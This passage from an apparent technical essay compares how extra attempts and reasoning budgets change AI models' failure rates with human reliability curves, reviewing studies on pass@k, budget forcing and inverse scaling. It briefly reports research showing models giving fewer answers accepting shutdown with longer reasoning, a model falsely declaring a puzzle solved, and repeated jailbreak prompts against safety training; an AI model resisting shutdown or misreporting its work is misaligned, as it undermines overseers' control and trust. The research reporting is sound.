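Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. The failure probability on each problem falls exponentially with k, but problems vary in difficulty, and a few very hard ones dominate the average as k grows. For example, if an agent has a 50% success rate on every task in a benchmark, its average failure rate after k attempts is 1/2^k. If its success rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it still succeeds half the time with one attempt, but its average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1).

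| Attempts | Failures if all tasks are equally hard | Failures if success rates are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 1% |

The general case works the same way. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across the benchmark. The average failure rate after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, the only tasks that still contribute are those with a small p, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose f(p) behaves like A·p^(b−1) near zero, for some constants A and b. Substituting u = kp turns the integral into

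A·k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = A·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number once b is fixed. The average failure rate is therefore a power law in k. With b at 1, doubling the attempts halves the failure rate. With b at 0.2, which means many more nearly impossible tasks, doubling them cuts it by only 13%.

Schaeffer and colleagues state the result for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate when failures are rare. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this particular concentration of hard tasks. The same kind of mixture can make an agent's hazard rate seem to decline with task length.

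They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 prompts that researchers had used repeatedly to try to get past models' safety training. As expected, the failure rate on each individual problem and prompt fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an informative exception to the power law. Attempts eventually succeeded on every prompt, so it had no group of nearly impossible ones, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

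The result also suggests a way to forecast the effect of more attempts with less compute. An analyst can estimate the distribution of success rates across tasks and calculate the average curve from it, instead of extending the observed curve. On simulated data, this reduced the error in b to about a tenth. But the forecast for large numbers of attempts still depends on tasks with no observed successes. If an agent fails all 250 attempts at a task, its success rate could be one in a thousand or exactly zero, and a few thousand more attempts would help only in the first case.

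### Why extra attempts need a checker

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts is right. This is useful in practice only if there is a way to recognise the right attempt. Software tests can often do this for programs and proof checkers can for formal proofs, but there is no such tool for ordinary maths answers.

Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.4% with 10,000. Without a checker to identify the right answers, they selected one answer per problem by majority vote, by the scores of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), or by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

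Majority voting levels off because more votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. Twenty attempts will include the right answer 99.9% of the time, but in a vote among a thousand attempts, the common wrong answer will almost certainly win. With enough votes, the success rate therefore settles at the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

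A better checker might close much of the gap, because the model's correct answers usually came with sound reasoning that a good enough checker could recognise. Brown and colleagues read 105 reasoning traces behind correct answers to simpler maths problems and judged more than 90% of them sound, including most of those on problems the model rarely got right.

Even software tests can give wrong results. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

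Accepting wrong solutions does more damage as tasks get harder. Suppose an agent is right in 1% of its attempts, and the tests accept 1% of its wrong solutions. Then only about half of the accepted solutions are right. With more attempts, some solution will almost certainly pass, but it will still be wrong half the time. If the agent were right in 20% of its attempts, 96% of the solutions accepted by the same tests would be right. In human reliability analysis terms, extra attempts with a poor checker turn a failure to respond into a wrong response.

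This matters when comparing one long run with several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues calculated what each model would score with its whole token budget in one run and with the same budget split equally among ten. They used the largest budgets tested and counted a split budget as a success if any of the ten runs succeeded:

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
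| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench, counting scores above the median as successes | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The biggest gains from ten runs are on the two question-answering benchmarks, where a real user would have to choose among ten answers without an answer key. The other benchmarks involve work with software tools, and a run needs many tokens before it can succeed at all. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs did better than one once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 per run. On FrontierMath, they needed at least 9 million in total, and three of the newer models did worse with the split budget even at the maximum of 10 million.

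A checker can help within a single run too. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeatedly raised their success rate by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points without it. Some of the extra gain may come from ruling out wrong answers and trying others.

### Unsolved mathematics with a perfect checker

A recent test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined longer runs, repeated attempts and a very reliable checker. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

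GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. The agent could keep working until the checker accepted a proof, so every failed attempt ended when the budget ran out. These are therefore the kind of failure that a time-reliability curve measures, in which no response comes by the deadline. Making proofs checkable probably used part of the budget. An AI-generated proof for an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

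Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300. More attempts at the original limit might not have solved any of them, so the larger budget per attempt probably mattered.

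Astra also made 172 attempts at the other 63 problems and solved none. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt at every problem had the same 7% chance, the 192 attempts would have solved about 13 different problems. Instead, ten of the 14 successes were on two problems that Astra solved every time. Even this few attempts clearly show the variation in difficulty that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

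The 63 failures don't show that the problems are too hard for AI. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

### Turning the curves into time multipliers

To compare these results with human reliability analysis, an analyst can divide the failure rate at a larger budget by the rate at a smaller one. In the 2024 experiment on SWE-bench Lite, the failure rate fell from 84.1% with one attempt to 44% with 250, a ratio of 0.52. That increase in attempts is about eight doublings, so each doubling multiplied the failure rate by 0.92 on average (the eighth root of 0.52).

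The table shows the same calculation for the newer results and for THERP's nominal diagnosis curve. The failure rates for the four benchmarks from McFadyen and colleagues are averages over six models, calculated from the gains and the scores at the largest budget.

| Tasks | Increase in budget or time | Failure rate | Multiplier per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, 2024 | 1 to 250 attempts | 84.1% to 44% | 0.92 |
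| FrontierMath | 1 to 10 million tokens | 49% to 38% | 0.92 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 to 10 million tokens | 35.6% to 34.3% | 0.92 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 70% to 58% | 0.97 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 to 30 million tokens | 33.0% to 32.7% | 0.99 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | About $20,000 to $220,000 for all problems | 97% to 93% | 0.99 |
| THERP | 1 to 10 minutes | 100% to 10% | 0.50 |
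| THERP | 30 to 60 minutes | 0.1% to 0.01% | 0.10 |
| THERP | 60 to 1,500 minutes | 0.01% to 0.001% | 0.61 |

Even the flattest part of THERP's curve is much steeper than any of the AI results. If each doubling of the budget multiplies the failure rate by 0.92, cutting that rate to a tenth would take about 28 doublings, or a budget hundreds of millions of times as large. On THERP's curve, an extra half-hour gives the same reduction. SPAR-H's multipliers also give similarly large reductions for extra time.

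The three results of 0.92 are not good evidence for a standard multiplier. The FrontierMath row is based on 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models. The TerminalBench row covers less than half a doubling. The SWE-bench Lite experiment used its budget for more attempts, not longer ones. The Erdős row is also rough, because Epoch AI spent the extra money unevenly across problems and changed the software along the way.

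The comparison with THERP is also somewhat unfair to the agents. An analyst applies THERP's curve to a diagnosis that trained crews can be expected to make eventually, whereas these benchmarks include tasks that the agents may never solve. On a single task, extra attempts can be far more valuable. If attempts are independent and the checker is perfect, doubling their number squares the failure probability, because (1 − p)^(2k) is the square of (1 − p)^k. The multiplier for a doubling is therefore the failure probability itself:

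| Failure probability before doubling | After doubling | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.10 |

An agent that fails a task 10% of the time would thus get THERP's tenfold reduction from one extra attempt. A nuclear analyst mostly deals with tasks where failure is already rare, so the last row may be more relevant than a benchmark average. But the reduction depends heavily on the checker, because a second attempt changes nothing if the agent's failures are wrong answers that the checker accepts.

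AISI's July results allow a rough calculation for longer runs by current models. The leading models' time horizon on security tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. If METR's log-logistic curve applies at both budgets with an assumed slope of 0.7, the failure rate on a 14-hour task falls from 49% to 20%. Each doubling of the token budget then multiplies the failure rate by 0.81, a larger reduction than in any of the benchmark averages.

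The 14-hour horizon is uncertain, however, because it is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the set, which AISI lists as 12 hours. AISI also found that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, almost always succeeded on the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget can hardly improve their results.

A one-minute task would have a different multiplier. If it takes an agent only thousands of tokens, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million should make no difference, so the multiplier would be 1. The multiplier can also change along a single curve, because equal gains in percentage points don't produce a constant ratio. In the invented set of 100 tasks, each of the first eight doublings solves ten more tasks. The first reduces failures from 100 to 90, a multiplier of 0.9, and the eighth reduces them from 30 to 20, a multiplier of 0.67. Later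 doublings solve no more tasks, so their multiplier is 1.

Measuring budgets in money makes it even harder to apply one model's multiplier to another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Claude Fable 5 on the company's general index at about a third of the cost. A $300 limit may therefore constrain one model much more than another.

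The evidence contradicts the premise that a given change in budget has about the same effect on every task. The ratio might be more stable if analysts expressed the budget as a multiple of what successful runs on a task normally need, as the Human Cognitive Reliability model does with minutes. That would separate tasks on which the agent is short of tokens from those on which it already has plenty. It would not work for problems like the 63 that Astra never solved, because they have no successful runs to base the estimate on.

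## Reasoning cut short by a budget

When a model reaches its token limit in the middle of its reasoning, the result depends on what the software around it does. If the software stops the run, the result is a non-response, like that of a crew still discussing the fault at the deadline. If the software instead makes the model answer at once from the reasoning it has so far, the result is closer to a rushed response. Telling the model its limit at the start can let it choose a shorter method, as a crew might if it knew it had ten minutes.

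A model whose reasoning is cut short by a budget is only loosely comparable to a rushed crew. People short of time usually know it and hurry throughout, whereas a model that gets no warning reasons at its normal pace until its budget runs out.

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) repeatedly asked Qwen3-8B for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per run. One run gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made a division error, wrongly ruled out 97, and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit. A scorer that records only right or wrong would give the last two runs zero, although only the third ran out of tokens.

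### Budget forcing

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to set the length of a model's reasoning. They first trained an open model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning traces. To end its reasoning early, their software inserts the marker that normally closes the trace, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model then writes its best answer so far. To extend the reasoning, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" and found three.

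They tested the model on 30 competition maths problems (AIME 2024), 500 mostly easier ones (MATH500) and 198 science questions at PhD level (GPQA Diamond):

| Reasoning budget | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops when it likes | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Forced answer at about 30,000 tokens | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Extended twice with "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
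| Best result with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The best AIME result was 17 problems solved instead of 15, using about 7,300 reasoning tokens. Accuracy levelled off after six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

The forced answers at 30,000 tokens are more relevant to running out of time. They improved scores slightly, adding two correct answers on MATH500 and two on GPQA Diamond. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to runs stuck in endless loops, which could now finish with a best guess instead of counting as failures.

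### Telling the model its limit

To plan for a limit, a model must track how much of its budget it has used, and the s1 model did this poorly. When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a token limit in the prompt, the model kept to it in only two of five test settings, and its best AIME score was 40%. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps. In another test, they allowed up to 512 steps, and the model overran its context window on 12 of the 30 problems.

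Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to keep to a stated length. They added "Think for n tokens" to each maths problem, with n between 100 and 4,000, and used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − tokens used|

A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. A second version, L1-Max, treats n as a maximum and earns more for correct answers that use fewer tokens.

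With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing and was at least twice as accurate. These figures imply that the forced answers were right roughly a fifth of the time. However, Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to a model trained to reason for up to 24,000 tokens, while L1 was trained with short limits. The gap therefore reflects this training as well as L1 being given the limit in advance.

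In both cases accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the reasoning length, but L1's slope was about two-thirds as steep. An analyst who measured the effect of a tight limit by forcing answers would overestimate how much accuracy a model like L1 loses.

L1's average length was within about 3% of the target on maths but 20% to 40% off in other subjects, and individual runs can miss by more than the average. An operator with a hard limit would still have to enforce it and decide what to do with runs that exceed it.

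Two similar terms are easy to confuse here. *s1* uses "budget forcing" for an intervention the model can't predict, but *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses "Budget Force" for a prompt that states the model's limit in advance. An analyst comparing results needs to check which method the researchers used.

Other recent work aims for a good answer wherever the reasoning stops. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) defines the goal as maximizing the expected score across a range of budgets. It describes an earlier system, AnytimeReasoner, that cuts reasoning traces at random lengths during training and trains a separate component to answer from the fragments. The paper criticizes AnytimeReasoner for drawing these lengths from a fixed distribution, which doesn't adapt as the model improves.

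*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) measures the same ability by recording complete traces, cutting each one at several checkpoints, and asking the model for an answer from each fragment. One set of runs gives the accuracy of forced answers at every checkpoint, which makes it convenient to draw a curve like those for control-room crews. But this method can't show what the model would have done if it had known the limit.

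### Does too little budget mean certain failure?

SPAR-H sets the failure probability to 1 when the available time is inadequate. To see where this holds for models, let u be the share of runs still unfinished at the limit, a the accuracy of the runs that finished, and g the accuracy of forced answers from the rest. Then

failure rate = u(1 − g) + (1 − u)(1 − a)

Suppose 30% of runs are unfinished and 90% of the finished runs are right. If the software stops the unfinished runs without an answer, g is 0 and the failure rate is 37%. If it forces an answer and 20% of the forced answers are right, g is 0.2 and the failure rate is 31%.

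SPAR-H's rule corresponds to u = 1 and g = 0. The rule holds when the output ends without an answer, but not when the model answers from partial reasoning. It also fails when a model that is told its limit uses a shorter method, because the task then requires less time.

The value of g can be above zero even if the partial reasoning didn't help. On a question with four options, guessing alone gives 25%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would almost never be right, but a model might still solve an easy problem with hardly any reasoning. A tester can check whether the partial reasoning helped by also forcing an answer before any reasoning and comparing the two scores.

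Stopping a model's reasoning early sometimes improves its performance. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models did better on a test about other people's beliefs when their reasoning was capped than when they chose how long to reason.

Forcing an answer replaces some non-responses with wrong responses. The failure rate doesn't show this change because both count as failures, but in a control room, closing the wrong valve can be worse than doing nothing. For some tasks, a partial answer is also worthless. The first half of a list of moves doesn't solve a puzzle, even if every move is right.

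### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

That last kind of task led to a public argument in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. They gave the Anthropic and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between models. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to reason less, although most runs used far fewer tokens than allowed. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

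One of the puzzles was Tower of Hanoi, for which a model had to write out every move. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, calculates how many disks a model could solve for within the 64,000-token limit. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write. Twelve disks therefore need about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen need about 82,000. With thirteen disks, a model was certain to fail to give a complete answer however well it reasoned, which matches SPAR-H's rule that failure is certain when the available time is inadequate.

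Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed before nine disks, where listing the moves takes only a few thousand tokens. He argued that the models were cutting their answers short on purpose, and cited a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". He also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They did very well using under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would take about 330,000. But he ran too few trials for a firm result, and writing a known program is a different task from carrying out 32,767 moves.

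His other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but models had still been given a score of zero for not solving these versions.

According to The Decoder, Lawsen said that his reply was a joke full of errors and that he hadn't expected it to spread. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the reply on those grounds and defended the Apple results. Still, the reply's arithmetic about output length is easy to check, and the impossible puzzles were a real mistake.

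In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended their results on the remaining puzzles by looking at where the first wrong move occurred. With ten disks, it typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, and with eight disks, around move 40 or 50 of 255. Truncating or deliberately abbreviating an answer doesn't explain an illegal move that early. Giving the models the solution method didn't help. On River Crossing, most of them failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

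The Apple data may be missing some truncated responses, because the researchers filtered out responses that didn't follow the requested format. They describe 25 runs per puzzle size but report one accuracy of 18.2%, which 25 runs can't produce. That figure must come from a different number of runs, perhaps because of the filter.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports similar evidence. With up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, no run reached the limit. But the Apple results looked much weaker on River Crossing. Gemini reliably solved versions with up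 to 100 pairs when the boat held four, and had trouble mainly with four or five pairs when the boat held three.

The output limit explains the failures on the largest puzzles, as the critics said, but not the collapse at eight to ten disks. The models tested were from early 2025. Meyerson and colleagues later solved the 20-disk puzzle by having models vote on each move.

Another objection was that the models were tested without the tools they normally have. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a model without tools when products such as ChatGPT can run code. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to study reasoning, and that a program would only show that the model knew a standard solution. For a reliability estimate, the relevant setup is the one people will use.

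### What to record about each run

Much of this argument could have been avoided if the results had shown why each run ended. A score of zero can have at least six explanations, and each leaves different evidence:

| Why the run failed | Example | What the tester should record |
|---|---|---|
| A complete answer can't fit | Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks and 64,000 tokens | Length of the shortest valid answer |
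| The task has no solution | River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three | Result of a solver run before the test |
| The limit came before the answer | Qwen3-8B, still testing primes at 4,096 tokens | Which limit ended the run |
| The model was going in circles | Two Gemini models solving Tower of Hanoi together | Repeated positions or actions |
| The model stopped partway by itself | A move list abbreviated to save space | Unused budget and the missing part |
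| The answer was complete but wrong | Qwen3-4B on seven disks | First wrong step |

In the last example, from *BeyondBench* (2025), the model made an illegal move at step 23, continued to step 63, and reported the puzzle solved, although seven disks need at least 127 moves. More tokens would hardly have helped, since the model stopped as if it had finished.

Token counts alone don't always show whether a run was cut short. Jiang and colleagues couldn't tell whether runs of exactly 4,096 tokens had finished naturally or hit the limit, so they counted them all as unfinished. A tester should record which of these happened, whether the model was told its limit, whether the software forced an answer and with what words, and how many runs were discarded and why. The tester should also score forced answers separately from those of runs that finished normally.

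A run that hit its limit may have failed for another reason. The two Gemini models mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching a solution, so a larger budget would have led only to more such moves. The best check is to save the state of some interrupted runs and continue them with a higher limit. If most then succeed, the budget caused the failures.

With such records, a tester can report the shares of correct, wrong and unfinished runs at each budget. Jiang and colleagues model them as competing risks, a method from survival analysis for cases that can end in more than one way. At every point, an unfinished run has one hazard rate for finishing correctly and another for finishing wrongly. If S(B) is the share still unfinished at budget B, and A(B) is the accuracy among finished runs, then

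failure rate = 1 − A(B) × (1 − S(B))

This has the same form as the IDHEAS-ECA formula, with S(B) as the probability of running out of time, Pt, and 1 − A(B) as the probability of an error, Pc. IDHEAS-ECA normally treats Pc as unaffected by extra time, but for models Pc can change with the budget. Suppose 20 of 100 runs finish within 1,000 tokens and 18 of those are right, while 80 finish within 4,000 tokens and 60 of those are right. Pt falls from 80% to 20%, but Pc rises from 10% to 25% because longer runs are more often wrong. A tester who left out unfinished runs would report 90% accuracy at the small budget and 75% at the large one, even though the large budget produced more than three times as many correct answers.

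## When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, a model gets fewer answers right when it reasons for longer, even with plenty of tokens left. This is called inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to provoke it, but the models they tested stayed accurate with extended reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks.

### Tasks designed to provoke the effect

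The study covered nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they requested a certain amount of reasoning, either through phrases such as "think harder" and a token limit in the prompt or through the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. In the natural setup, the prompt didn't mention a budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers sorted the five answers by length.

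They describe five failure patterns:

| Failure pattern | Task | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction by irrelevant material | Count two objects mentioned among irrelevant statistics or program code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with statistics and to about 80% with code |
| Mistaking an easy question for a famous hard one | Answer a trivial question worded like a well-known paradox | o3 did better when extra text disguised the paradox |
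| Replacing a sound first guess with a misleading pattern | Predict students' grades from their habits | Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress |
| Losing focus in a long deduction | Solve logic puzzles with many linked clues | In the natural setup, longer answers were less accurate |
| More worrying answers about AI risk | Say whether being switched off is acceptable | Sonnet 4's share of accepting answers fell from 60% to 47% |

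The last pattern is different because its question, unlike a counting question, has no correct answer. It was also unusual, since o3's share of accepting answers rose from 72% to 76% and most of the other 14 sets of AI-risk questions showed flat or noisy trends.

One counting question from Gema and colleagues mentions an apple and an orange, adds a friend's riddle that gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is two. In the reasoning traces, models were often distracted by the probability at first, then considered the simple answer, then returned to the probability and answered incorrectly. They tended to try to use everything in the prompt. This helps when every number is relevant, but longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a use for an irrelevant number.

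In the grade-prediction task, more reasoning can lead a model to abandon a sound first guess even when the prompt contains no irrelevant riddle. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the students' real grades, far more than sleep or stress. For a student who studies a lot but sleeps badly, a quick guess based on study hours would be a high grade, which is probably right. With more reasoning, the model may lower its prediction because of the poor sleep. Opus 4, Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse at this task as the requested reasoning increased, but Qwen3-32B got better. Showing the models eight or sixteen other students with their grades largely corrected the problem.

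The largest logic puzzles take about 6,400 tokens to solve by a direct route, and the models had 16,000 for reasoning, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain the results. In the longest traces, the models tested one hypothesis after another and questioned deductions that were already sound.

### Correct answers that models abandon

Zhou and colleagues used budget forcing to get answers from two open models every 500 tokens, up to 16,000. On 60 competition maths problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On one problem, it had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had reasoned that this was an overcount and changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong, and in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the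 right answer.

The examples are more convincing than the statistics. A drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem, which is impossible with one run per problem. The paper reports that between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, 79 answers changed from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. With one run per problem, that net loss of 55 answers would have reduced the model's score to zero.

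Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for the same behaviour within single traces. They cut each trace after every step, made the model answer, and noted the step at which it first answered correctly. On questions about images and diagrams, stopping at that step would have raised the accuracy of small open models by nearly 10 points on average. This is not a usable stopping rule, because it requires knowing the right answer. Simply stopping earlier saved tokens but did not prevent the loss of correct answers.

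Some of these early correct answers could be lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four options at ten points has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once. However, models lost correct answers on 24% of free-form questions, compared with 11% of multiple-choice ones, so lucky picks from a short list can't be the main explanation.

The largest drops in accuracy come from forcing a model to continue reasoning long after it would otherwise have stopped. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of three small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On school maths problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with about 16,000. Dividing 16,000 tokens among separate attempts and taking a majority vote instead raised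 accuracy about 10 points above the 385-token baseline.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line and follow a bell curve, and so does the score around the best answer. If d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and v is the sum of their variances, then

expected score = exp(−d²/(2v)) / √(2πv)

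If a model's answers are normally distributed with variance v around a wrong answer, and the right answer is a distance d away, the probability density at the right answer increases with v until v = d², then decreases. Some extra spread puts more answers near the right one, but too much sends most of them elsewhere. In the experiment, answers became more varied as the reasoning got longer, and the researchers conclude that the early gain is largely an illusion produced by randomness. That conclusion is doubtful, because the model already got 82% of the problems right, so random changes should have spoiled more answers than they fixed. Randomness better explains the later fall in accuracy.

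Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured inconsistency directly. They divided each model's error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong option, and mostly variance if it picks a different option each time. Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. One study defined incoherence as variance divided by total error and sampled Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models at least 30 times on most questions. For a given question, the longer half of a model's runs was more incoherent than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

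### Does length cause the errors?

The main objection to these studies is that confusion could cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. Suppose 80% of a model's runs on a question go smoothly, take 1,000 tokens and are right 95% of the time. In the other 20%, the model gets confused, uses 4,000 tokens and is right 30% of the time. Accuracy would then be 95% for the short runs and 30% for the long ones. But if the confused runs would have been right only 10% of the time when stopped at 1,000 tokens, the extra reasoning helped. Stopping every run at 1,000 tokens would lower overall accuracy from 82% to 78%.

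There is evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and found that longer ones were less accurate. In the cases the researchers examined, the extra length typically came from a critical early mistake, and the model rarely recovered. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared 16 answers to each question and subtracted the question's averages. This prevents hard questions from creating a false link between length and error, but an early mistake in an answer can still create one.

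The designs differ in how well they deal with the objection:

| Design | Could confusion explain the result? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare long and short answers to different questions | Yes | Harder questions also take longer |
| Sort several answers to one question by length | Yes | Some runs go wrong early and then take longer |
| Set a budget for all runs and compare the averages | No | The wording of the request may matter as well as the length |
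| Force the model to continue with "Wait" | No | The model would not normally reason this way |
| Cut the same trace at several points | No | An early forced answer may be a lucky guess |

Gema and colleagues' controlled setup compares averages at each requested budget, so the objection doesn't apply to Opus 4's decline on the counting questions. It does apply to their most dramatic result, which appeared only in the natural setup: with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. The consistent falls on the logic puzzles also come from the natural setup, and the controlled results on those puzzles were mixed.

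Hägele and colleagues found that runs that happened to be longer were more incoherent. But when they raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An analyst who used natural lengths to predict the effect of a bigger budget would have been misled into expecting more incoherence.

### Newer models

In 2026 tests, more reasoning usually helped. On *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgement, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5.5 models gave better estimates at higher effort settings. On *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, GPT-5.5 improved up to the high effort setting but no further at the setting above it.

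The clearest recent decline is in *CaveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical devices. On the same 200 questions, moving from low to high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Gemini's drop, from 31 correct answers to 16, is unlikely to be chance alone. Sol also fell from 70% to 50% on one type of device, but each type had only ten questions, so the difference is two answers.

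Other declines are much smaller. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested models on words such as "this" whose meaning depends on context. Accuracy fell slightly when Opus 4.6 went from high to maximum effort and when Gemini 3 Pro went from low to high, but each model's scores varied by at most about 2.5 points across all settings. GPT-5.2 improved from 15.6% without reasoning to 94.2% at its highest setting. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), Grok 4.3 lost 0.2 points with more effort, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained 7.3.

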